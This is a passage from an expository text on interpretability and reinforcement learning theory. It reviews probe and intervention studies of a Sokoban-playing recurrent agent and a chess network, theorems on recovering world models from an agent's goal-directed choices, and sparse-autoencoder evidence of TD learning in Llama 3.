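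The correct answer depends on what the agent does in the rest of the level, so Bush and colleagues recorded 3,000 episodes and trained linear probes to predict the answers from the agent's activations. For each possible answer, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 32 numbers at a square, and it predicts the answer with the highest sum. With five possible answers, it has only 160 weights. The answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions, and averaged it over the five answers. On new levels, the probes did far better than similar probes that received the picture of the board instead of the agent's activations.

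*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent of the same design on harder levels. A probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 86 per cent and predicted at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps in advance. A probe for the agent's own movements had an F1 score of 72 per cent. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually form routes from boxes to targets, though some arrows are missing or wrong.

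### Could the probe be doing the planning?

A probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Suppose we train a probe on many agents in our six-place maze to predict which way each would turn at B. If the activations contain the rewards at D and E, the probe can compare them and predict a turn towards the larger one. It could be right every time even if no agent had computed which way to turn at B.

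One safeguard is to keep the probe simple, since a linear probe that reads a single square can't trace a route across the board. Bush and colleagues also tried probes that read a square and its eight neighbours. The extra squares helped a lot when the probe read the picture of the board but hardly at all when it read the agent's activations, so the network must already have brought information about distant boxes and walls to each square. But this information might be only the inputs to a plan, such as the distance to the nearest target in each direction, which the probe then combines. Comparing the probe with one that reads only the board doesn't rule this out.

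Researchers can determine whether the network uses the information by intervening on the network, but they need to compare the effects with those of random changes of the same size, because almost any large disturbance can alter an agent's behaviour.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues built two types of level, each with a short and a long route, and rotated and reflected them to get 200 levels of each type. In one type, the agent has to walk to the part of the board with the boxes. In the other, it has to push a box to a distant target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

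To change the agent's plan, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. They also added the weights for a direction at one square, to start the agent or the box along the long route. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights. The table gives the success rates in per cent, averaged over five sets of weights.

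| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random weights worked surprisingly often in some runs, but the probe's weights worked better in every layer. The intervention marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. The network can therefore plan a route that its usual policy would not take, accurately enough to solve the level. But the agent may have had no expectation about the long route before the researchers intervened. As with running MuZero's model on an unlikely sequence, the experiment shows what the agent would plan if something pushed it toward that route.

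These levels were specially designed, and the changes were fairly crude. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study used standard hard levels and made the smallest change that raises the probe's total for a chosen direction to a set level $\alpha$. If $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ holds the probe's weights for that direction, the new activations are

$$h'=h+\frac{\max(0,\;\alpha-h\cdot p)}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,p.$$

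With $h=(3,1)$, $p=(1,2)$ and $\alpha=10$, the total starts at 5. The formula adds $(1,2)$ to the activations, which gives $(4,3)$ and a total of 10. The researchers also set the totals for the other answers to zero.

This sent the box in the chosen direction 49 per cent of the time. The agent seemed to resist pushes that would have left the box stuck, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which was 82.5 per cent of the time. For the agent's own movements, the figures were only 7 and 21 per cent, even though the probe for those movements predicted them fairly well. Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a network uses what the probe reads. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it.

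A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), examined the network's channels without using probes. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers, called channels, for every square. The study found that many of these 96 channels each stand for a direction. If a "right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Directly changing these channels redirected the agent in 86 per cent of cases for box movements and 53 per cent for agent movements. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the earlier probes had less effect because they also gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

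They classed 59 channels as carrying the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 58 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for 37 randomly chosen plan channels. There is very good evidence that this kind of network, when playing Sokoban, stores and uses the plan it will carry out. The evidence comes from prediction, interventions and the network's weights, and the main findings also held in four separately trained networks.

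### Predicting the next five actions

Someone who only wants to predict an agent's next actions may have easier options than decoding its plan. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared three sources of information: an explicit plan, the network's activations, and a simulation of the agent in a learned world model. Of their four Sokoban agents, MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a world model. The other two are a DRC agent and IMPALA, which is model-free and shows no sign of planning.

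For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. The predictor for MuZero was right 40 per cent of the time when it received only the board and the current action, and 87 per cent of the time when it also received the sequence of moves that MuZero's search had visited most. For the DRC agent and IMPALA, adding the agent's activations improved accuracy only moderately.

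Chung and colleagues offer two explanations for those improvements. The activations may contain a plan, or they may simply describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Their predictor was a multi-layer network, so it could compute much more from the activations than a linear probe could. IMPALA's activations helped too, which makes the second explanation plausible for at least part of the gain.

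Simulation worked best when the world model was accurate. For the DRC agent and IMPALA, it gave better predictions than the explicit plans gave for MuZero and Thinker. The researchers then made accurate models harder to learn, for example by shrinking the model or randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions. This generally reduced the accuracy of action predictions more for simulation than for explicit plans. An agent in a faulty simulation sees boards unlike those in its training and may behave oddly, but an agent often still follows a faulty plan.

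A second task was to predict whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen blue tile within five steps. The activations of the DRC agent and IMPALA didn't help the predictor. The tile had no effect on the reward, so the agents had probably learned to ignore it. An agent may therefore have no expectation about a consequence that an observer cares about, even if the agent's plan leads to it.

### Routes that the agent drops

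All of these predictions concern what the agent will do. To find alternatives, researchers have to look at how a plan changes before the agent carries it out. Bush and colleagues decoded plans after each tick and saw routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In one level, the first route pushed a box down into a corridor, where that box would have cut the agent off from another one. Over the next few ticks, the agent switched to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one.

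They also built levels to test whether the agent uses extra time to look further ahead. A corridor has a box and a target at its far end and a second target at its entrance, with another box beside it. The obvious move is to push that box onto the nearby target, but this blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but had to stand still for three steps first when it was 14 squares long. In decoded examples from the longest corridors, the agent's planned route grew backwards from the far end, and when it reached the entrance, the agent dropped the blocking push from its plan.

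The agent sometimes makes this extra time for itself. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that it often walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box. Its plan was worse than usual when it began a circle and improved faster while it walked. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles.

A route that appears in the probe's output for two ticks and then vanishes could be a candidate that the agent rejected or a mistake by the probe. The researchers trained the probe on moves that the agent went on to make, so an arrow that the agent never follows counts as an error. The vanished arrows form a connected route, which is some evidence that the agent considered it, but a probe that had learned to mark squares between boxes and targets might produce the same picture.

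The 2025 study gives better evidence because it reads the routes directly from the channels and explains how they compete. Some weights copy activity in a "right" channel to the next square on the right, which extends a route forwards from a box. Other weights extend routes backwards from targets. Walls produce negative activity, which the same weights carry back along the route, erasing the route so that another can replace it. In one level, a route ran into a wall, and the network backed out and found another. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

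Taufeeque and colleagues also built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes were active at first. Channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so the slightly stronger route soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The 2024 study had found no sign of plans held at the same time and had concluded, with little confidence, that the network does not search by comparing plans.

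This is good causal evidence that the network can hold a candidate route and then drop it. It goes further than the evidence from alternating sweeps in rats, where nobody has removed one path to see what happens to the choice. But the clearest examples come from levels built for the purpose, so we don't know how often the agent weighs complete alternatives in ordinary play. The dropped route is more than a one-time deviation, because following it means acting differently at several squares in succession, but it covers only one box's journey and doesn't specify what the agent would do elsewhere. In the long-corridor levels, the dropped push is also what the same agent would have done with less time to think.

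### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search similar to MuZero's. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studies Leela's policy network without the search, where it chooses a move in a single pass. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads move information between squares.

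Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, running the network on a chess puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move. They then copied the activations at one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much this reduced the network's preference for the correct move. The effect was unusually large at certain squares involved in later moves of the best line, such as the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply. They also found attention heads that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where the network favoured a single line.

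Much like the Sokoban interventions, patching answers the objection to probes, because it changes the network's choice without a probe. But the network's preferred first move is part of the line being decoded, so this is evidence about a continuation the network expects to play. That continuation also includes the replies the network expects from the opponent, who might reply differently. Bush and colleagues point out that the study did not investigate whether the network can plan in a wider sense.

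*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network considers more than one line and can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions. If a second line affects the choice of move, the network must represent something about it. That could be a full continuation with a judgement of where it leads, or just a threat on a particular square.

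It would be easier to tell if researchers could decode the whole position that the network expects. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. They trained a network to predict the grid several steps later, then used the part that produces its final grid to turn its intermediate activations into grids as well. For networks that predicted three steps ahead, these grids almost always matched the true intermediate grids if the researchers had also trained the networks to reproduce their input. The match was much worse without that extra training, and the method did not work on a larger chess network.

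### What the agent expects of a dropped route

Decoding a route that the agent dropped doesn't show that the agent expected a particular outcome from it, such as an unsolvable level or a certain amount of reward. The same is true of a path decoded from a rat. The evidence that the agent represents such outcomes is much weaker than the evidence that it represents routes.

In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for values attached to individual plans. A probe that read the whole board could recover the network's overall value estimate almost perfectly, but they found no sign of separate values for different plans when they probed single squares. They suggest the whole-board probe may simply count the squares the agent will step on. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so the number of steps largely determines the value of a level it is going to solve.

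The 2025 study found a closer counterpart to a value in the channels that hold the routes. Targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the network keeps the stronger of two conflicting routes. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this strength to an action value, but it doesn't reflect the route's length. A detour of ten steps reduces the reward by 1 point, as much as the agent gets for putting a box on a target, yet this penalty doesn't appear in the activations. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short route meet sooner, which gives it a head start. The researchers exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. It would therefore be wrong to read the strength of a dropped route as its expected reward.

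The negative activity that spreads back from a wall does represent a simpler expectation, that a route cannot get the box to its target. This may be all the agent needs to reject many routes. It is less clear how well the agent keeps track of routes it has stopped considering. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through a level to open a shorter route, the agent sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept to its old plan. They suggest the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. If so, it has no expectation about the new route, unlike the rats that seemed to expect unlocked doors to still be locked.

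We could test the accuracy of these expectations by saving the level when the agent drops a route, forcing it to take that route and checking whether it can still finish. The results could mislead us, because an agent can drop a route without expecting it to fail, as it may have done in the level with two equally good routes.

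## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The Sokoban and chess studies relied on access to a network's activations, and they mostly decoded its plan for the current position. An agent's choices can in principle reveal much more. If the agent is good at enough different tasks, its choices determine the approximate probability of every next state after every action. These probabilities make up a world model, which we can use to compute what would happen under any policy, including ones the agent has never followed.

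Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for agents that accept goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees its current state and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal rather than a fixed reward, and chooses its actions deterministically based on that goal.

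The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. An experimenter can combine these goals into a sequence or offer several sequences as alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. It can be much smaller than the number of time steps, because "eventually" sets no time limit.

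The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$,

$$\Pr(\text{agent achieves the goal})\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_\pi\Pr(\pi\text{ achieves the goal}).$$

With $\delta=0.2$, for example, the agent has to succeed at least 40 per cent of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves half the time. If $P$ is the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the theorem states that the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat P$ with

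$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

for any $n$ above 1.

### Bets on how often an action works

The proof gives a method for finding $\hat P$. For example, suppose that turning right at B in our maze leads to E with probability 0.7 and to D otherwise. Suppose also that the agent returns to S from C, D and E, so it can try again. We want to find the 0.7 from the agent's choices alone.

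We place the agent at S and give it an either-or goal. Whether it first goes left or right, it must then turn right at B ten times. If it first went left, it must reach E on at most $k$ of those turns, and if it first went right, on more than $k$. The first action only shows which half of the goal the agent has chosen. Because there is no time limit and the agent can always get back to B, its success then depends only on how many of the ten turns lead to E.

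| $k$ | Chance of reaching E at most $k$ times | Chance of reaching E more than $k$ times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The best agent therefore goes right for every $k$ up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from the switching point and divide by the number of attempts, which gives $6.5/10=0.65$. With ten attempts, any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. With 100 attempts, the agent would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695.

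We only need to see the agent's first action in pursuit of the goal. That action is evidence of what the agent expects from a long course of behaviour that it may never complete. We get the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place. With $\delta=0.5$, it may choose the less likely part of the goal if that part is at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. More attempts reduce the effect of such mistakes on the estimate.

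Each attempt adds two sub-goals (turning right at B, then landing in the right place) and the first action adds one, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. At that depth, with $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0$, the bound is 0.1. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy, the bound is the same at a depth of 501. The theorem assumes the agent is competent at every goal up to a given depth, but the proof uses only about $n$ goals.

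The bound is less reassuring for rare events. With $P=0.01$ and the same depth of 51, it is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. In 25 attempts, an event this rare has a 78 per cent chance of not happening. The best agent will therefore bet on "at most zero" straight away, and so would an agent that thought the event impossible. But if a policy took this action 100 times, the event would have a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once. An agent can therefore pass every test at this depth and still be badly wrong about such a policy.

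The method also needs goals that extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for goals it must reach with its first action but may fail at all others. They prove that its choices put no limit on any single transition probability. If the goal is to be at E next and the agent at B turns right, we learn only that right is at least as likely as left to lead there. If both actions led to E with the same probability, either choice would be optimal, whether that probability was 0.01 or 0.99. The longer goals avoid this problem because both halves of the goal concern the same action, so the agent has to judge how often that action works.

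### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. Each agent learned a model from this experience and used it to plan. The extraction algorithm had access only to the agents' choices.

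The researchers used simpler either-or goals than in the main proof, each offering a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. In our slippery maze, the agent could aim either to reach E in all ten of ten tries or to miss it in all $k$ of $k$ tries. The best agent prefers two misses ($0.3^2=0.09$) to ten successes ($0.7^{10}\approx0.028$), but prefers ten successes to three misses ($0.3^3=0.027$). Taking the midpoint, $k=2.5$, and solving $P^{10}=(1-P)^{2.5}$ gives an estimate of about 0.72.

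The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Greatest goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth and with every amount of training, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The models recovered from the better-trained agents were still fairly accurate, which suggests that a low average failure rate may be enough. The experiment shows that choices can reveal a model, but because these agents had explicit models from the start, it does not show whether an agent trained without one would acquire one.

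### From single steps to whole policies

Once we have the transition probabilities, we can compute the successor representation of any policy with the matrix formula given earlier. For the policy of always going right in the slippery maze, the estimate of 0.65 gives S a value of $0.81\times0.65\times2\approx1.05$ over one run, compared with the true value of 1.13.

Two steps leave little room for errors to build up, but longer policies can magnify them. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, describe the original version and improve it. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the model has the rewards right. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest total difference, over all next states, between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Then $\epsilon/2$ is the share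 of probability that the model puts on the wrong states at each step. For any policy, the original lemma limits the error in its value to

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The original proof lets the model misplace the same share of probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr instead track the part of the prediction that still agrees with reality. After $t$ steps, this is at least $(1-\epsilon/2)^t$, which leads to the bound

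$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}.$$

They also construct a pair of environments whose values differ by exactly this amount, so no smaller bound can hold in general. The table shows both bounds for a model that misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step ($\epsilon=0.02$).

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
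| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, which means looking about 100 steps ahead, this small error can account for half of the largest possible value. These are worst cases, in which the model wrongly predicts that the agent will leave a rewarding state and never earn reward again. In the 20-state experiment, the smallest average error was 0.031. If all five outcomes of each action were off by this much, the model would misplace about 8 per cent of the probability per step. After ten steps, as little as 45 per cent of its prediction might still match reality.

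Both bounds assume that the model is accurate in every state and for every action. A learned model is more likely to be accurate on average over its training data. For that case, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma with an extra term that grows with the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. This is consistent with the measurements of He and colleagues, who found that MuZero's model had larger errors for actions the agent was unlikely to take.

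### The environment's probabilities or the agent's beliefs

The theorem recovers the true probabilities, but we want to know what the agent expects, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent believes that turning right at B leads to E with probability 0.3, when the true probability is 0.7. With ten attempts, it switches at $k=3$, and the algorithm returns 0.25. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this estimate is close to 0.7, because the agent isn't competent enough. Given a choice between reaching E at most four times and more than four times, it picks the first, which has a 5 per cent chance of success, while the second has a 95 per cent chance.

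But 0.25 is quite a good estimate of the agent's belief. Richens and colleagues show that this holds more generally if we define competence as being nearly optimal according to the agent's own model, whatever the real environment is like. The same algorithm then recovers that model with the same error bound. This version allows for imperfect planning, but it assumes that the agent has a model and acts almost consistently with it.

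The experiment seems to have recovered the agents' beliefs. Longer goals should keep improving the estimates, but for the best-trained agents the error stopped falling at about 0.03. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, its observed frequency after 100 tries will typically be off by about 0.03. We would therefore expect the agents' own models to have about as much error as remained in the estimates. Comparing the recovered models with those the agents had learned would test this directly.

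The same problem arises for intentions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* defines intention in two ways, one based on the agent's own model of the world and the other on its behaviour in the real world. The paper proves that the two definitions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it also adapts optimally when the environment changes. A mistaken agent may not meet this condition, so its behaviour can suggest the wrong intention.

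An experimenter can test whether an agent's choices are consistent enough to read as beliefs. Goals about counts and runs should give similar probabilities for the same transition, and the estimates for all the states an action could lead to should add up to about 1. If either test fails, no single model explains the choices, and the algorithm's output may not reflect anything the agent believes.

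Even consistent choices can mislead us if the agent doesn't fully pursue the goal we give it. An agent that was punished for visiting E in earlier training might still avoid E. It would then switch too early, and we would mistake its aversion for a belief that turning right rarely leads to E. The overcautious blackjack agent posed the same problem.

A huge table that listed the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem. We could compute the transition probabilities from the table, even though nothing in it predicts a next state. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, claiming that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The method can also miss knowledge if an agent has learned its environment well but plans badly. A probe of the agent's activations might still find that knowledge.

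### Older ways of reading beliefs from choices

Representation theorems have long connected choices with beliefs. The best known, by the statistician Leonard Savage, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it had definite beliefs and utilities and always chose the action with the highest expected utility. The theorem derives both the beliefs and the utilities from the agent's preferences.

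Richens and colleagues object that this doesn't show whether the agent has learned anything true, since we may be able to assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that picks every action at random. Their main theorem avoids this problem by requiring the agent to actually succeed. Their altered version is closer to Savage's theorem because it also recovers beliefs that may be false. It tolerates some inconsistency and needs only the action the agent chooses, while Savage's theorem needs a complete ranking of the actions. But Savage infers what the agent wants as well as what it believes, while Richens and colleagues assume that the agent wants what the experimenter asked for.

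Another older result is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970). According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule. The theorem is often said to prove that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. But a controller that did the same thing in every state would follow a fixed rule, and we could learn nothing from its behaviour about what happens next.

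### Random agents and hidden states

Many real agents act partly at random and can't see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. With a random agent, the experimenter looks for the value of $k$ at which the more probable first action changes. This works only for failure rates below one half, because an agent can succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent without knowing which half of the goal is more likely. It can toss a coin to choose a half and then do its best.

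The guarantee is also weaker. With $P=0.5$, 25 attempts and a failure rate of zero, the error can reach 0.18, compared with 0.1 for an agent that never acts at random. With a failure rate of 0.4, these bounds rise to 0.28 and 0.13.

Cifuentes then shows that the same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when every state looks identical. This is surprising, since such an agent can't tell where it is, but it is possible because the goals have no time limit. After its first action, the agent can move at random, and it will eventually pass through B and turn right there as often as the goal requires. It only has to know in advance which half of the goal is more likely to come true.

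The experimenter also defines success by the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without observing that it has. Cifuentes points out that an agent with goals about its observations might not need to learn the hidden probabilities, and that the result might fail if the agent got less credit for succeeding slowly. The theorem leaves open how an agent that can't tell states apart could become so competent. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead assume that an experimenter can repeatedly reset the environment and bring the agent back to the same history, or close to it. They then recover a model of what the agent will observe, which is closer to what an agent with a limited view could have learned.

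Cifuentes also reduces the number of tasks the agent must be good at. A counting goal with 25 attempts must list every possible order of successes and failures, about 34 million sequences. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two sequences, like those in the 20-state experiment, are enough for agents that don't act at random, again with a failure rate below one half. The error then shrinks in proportion to $\log N/N$ for $N$ attempts.

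### Checking one transition at a time

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that realistic agents have a single failure rate for all goals. They prove that, for any suboptimal agent that responds only to its current state and goal, and any failure rate below 1, there is some goal, possibly a very long one, at which the agent does worse. Small weaknesses could add up over a long goal. If an agent performs a necessary step 99 per cent as reliably as possible, and a goal requires that step 500 times, the agent will succeed less than 1 per cent as often as the best policy.

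This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which sets a maximum depth and uses only a few of the goals up to that depth. But Richens and colleagues also conclude that, for any failure rate below 1, deeper goals can make the recovered model as accurate as we like. An imperfect agent of the kind Lu and colleagues describe can't keep one failure rate across all goals as the depth grows without limit.

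Their alternative is to certify transitions separately, using goals whose best chance of success depends on one transition only. The agent chooses between making the transition happen exactly $r$ times and exactly $r+1$ times. With 25 attempts and no failures, its switching point determines the probability to within about 0.02. If the agent has a failure rate of $\delta$ on these goals, the error can be larger by

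$$\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P),$$

and the remaining part of the bound also grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\delta)$. With $\delta=0.1$ and $P=0.5$, the extra term is 0.03. Unlike the error in the original theorem, it doesn't shrink as the goals get longer.

Lu and colleagues' algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are compatible with it. This makes it of little use for exploring an unknown environment, but it suits our question about accuracy, since we want to compare the agent's expectations with the facts. We can list the transitions that a policy would use and certify each one. In the slippery maze, the result of always going right depends on where that move leads from S and from B. An agent that is right about both can correctly predict how often this policy reaches E on a run from S, even if it is wrong about A and C.

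## Language models and the continuations they do not write

The method in the last section needs an agent that accepts many goals. Language models such as Llama and Claude accept instructions in ordinary words, but developers train them mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They still have a policy, in which the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the network gives every possible token a probability. While the model writes on its own, the only effect of an action is to add the chosen token to the end of the text.

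A program usually draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many texts. Suppose a model gives "hut" a probability of 5 per cent after "The hikers reached the", but the word drawn is "summit". The text that would have followed "hut" is an unsampled branch, like the path through B for the maze agent that goes left with probability 0.9. If we insert a word the model would almost never choose, such as "piano", and let it continue, we get a one-time deviation.

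A language model's policy changes only if its next-token probabilities change across many texts. Retraining the model changes them, and so does always taking the most probable token instead of drawing at random. A new prompt changes the model's state but not its policy. A model told to write like a pirate has the same next-token probabilities after each possible text as it had before. The other answers a model might have given to a question therefore mostly belong to the policy it is already following, and anyone can obtain them by restarting the model from the same text. It is harder to find out whether the network represents those answers while it writes something else.

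### Taking activations apart

For each token, a language model passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, and every layer adds to it. In Llama 3 70B (2024), the list has 8,192 numbers and goes through 80 layers. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because the network spreads each concept over many of them. Suppose a network marks surprise by adding $(1,1)$ to two of its numbers and reward by adding $(1,-1)$. The first number rises in both cases, so an observer can't tell from that number alone which one occurred.

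A sparse autoencoder looks for such patterns without being told what they are. It is a small network that turns the list $h$ into a list of features $z$, none of them below zero, and then rebuilds $h$ as a sum of fixed patterns, each multiplied by its feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\beta\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt list and $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the features. The second term pushes most features to zero, so a few patterns have to account for each list. In the example, one feature could then respond only to surprise. A researcher who trains a probe chooses the quantity in advance, but with an autoencoder the researcher has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

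*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) used this method to look for the quantities of reinforcement learning in Llama 3 70B. In one task, the model played a text game much like our maze, where it chose left or right to reach one of two places, then made another choice that led to a reward. It played 100 runs of 30 rounds, with random moves in the first seven rounds of each run. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. It often found the best route, while a version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

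Q-learning described the language model's choices better than a rule that counted only immediate rewards. One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learning model's TD error. Setting this feature to zero made the language model play worse and less like a Q-learner. Switching off the layer's feature least related to the TD error did not make its play less like Q-learning.

In a second task, Llama read the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5-by-5 grid and predicted what they would do next. Some of its features tracked those agents' action values, and switching off four features that tracked the TD error made its predictions clearly worse. These values belong to an agent that Llama only reads about. Q-learning values also concern the best policy, whereas an agent that is still learning follows a worse one. However, the main comparisons, with immediate rewards and with values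 learned from random rewards, do not show whether the features are closer to the values of the best policy or to those of the policy that produced the moves.

### The map of an observed walk

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of 401 names from a random walk on a network and had to predict the next name. The network had three communities of five closely connected nodes each, with only a few links between communities.

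Demircan and colleagues compared the features with two things the model might have learned: the table of single-step transitions and the successor representation (SR), which also counts visits further ahead. The best correlation was 0.62 for the SR and 0.49 for the transition table. The gap was wider for the learning signals, with 0.60 for the SR's temporal-difference (TD) error and 0.18 for the surprise computed from the transition table alone.

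When the researchers switched off the feature that best matched the SR's TD error, the model's accuracy at predicting the next name fell from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. Perfect knowledge of the network would give an accuracy of about 25 per cent, because the walk moves at random to one of about four neighbours. Switching off the feature also blurred the communities in the next layer and weakened the match with the SR.

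The match with the SR has another possible explanation. The walk can cross each link in both directions, so the names that tend to follow a given name also tend to come before it. If the network only recorded which names appear close together in the text, its activations might look much the same. Ekman and colleagues could separate prediction from association because their dots always appeared in one order, but this walk does not allow that test.

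Even if the model did learn a successor representation (SR), it learned the SR of the random walk it read. Nobody tested the model on a walker with a different rule, such as one that never leaves its community. A long random walk crosses every link, so the text contains enough information to predict the new walker. A model that had stored the random walk's SR would still predict visits to other communities, while a model that could recombine single steps would not, so testing on the new walker would distinguish the two.

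All these results come from one language model, with autoencoders trained only on these tasks. Demircan and colleagues name replication in other models as a next step.

### Forking tokens

Researchers can estimate what else a model might have written by running it many times on the same prompt and counting the results. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) did this with sentence openings that have more than one possible grammatical reading. It measured how strongly a model expected each reading by the share of completions that fitted that reading, and the completions were often split among several readings.

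Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, extended this to every token of an answer. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write an answer, and then went through it token by token. At each position $t$, they put in other tokens to which the model had given a fairly high probability, and had it finish the text many times from there. Another step used a language model to extract the final answer from each text. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after token $w$, the distribution at position $t$ is

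$$o_t=\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\,o_{t,w},$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before that position. Suppose we give a reward of 1 for one particular answer and 0 for any other, without discounting. Then $o_{t,w}$ contains the action value of writing $w$, and $o_t$ contains the value of the text so far.

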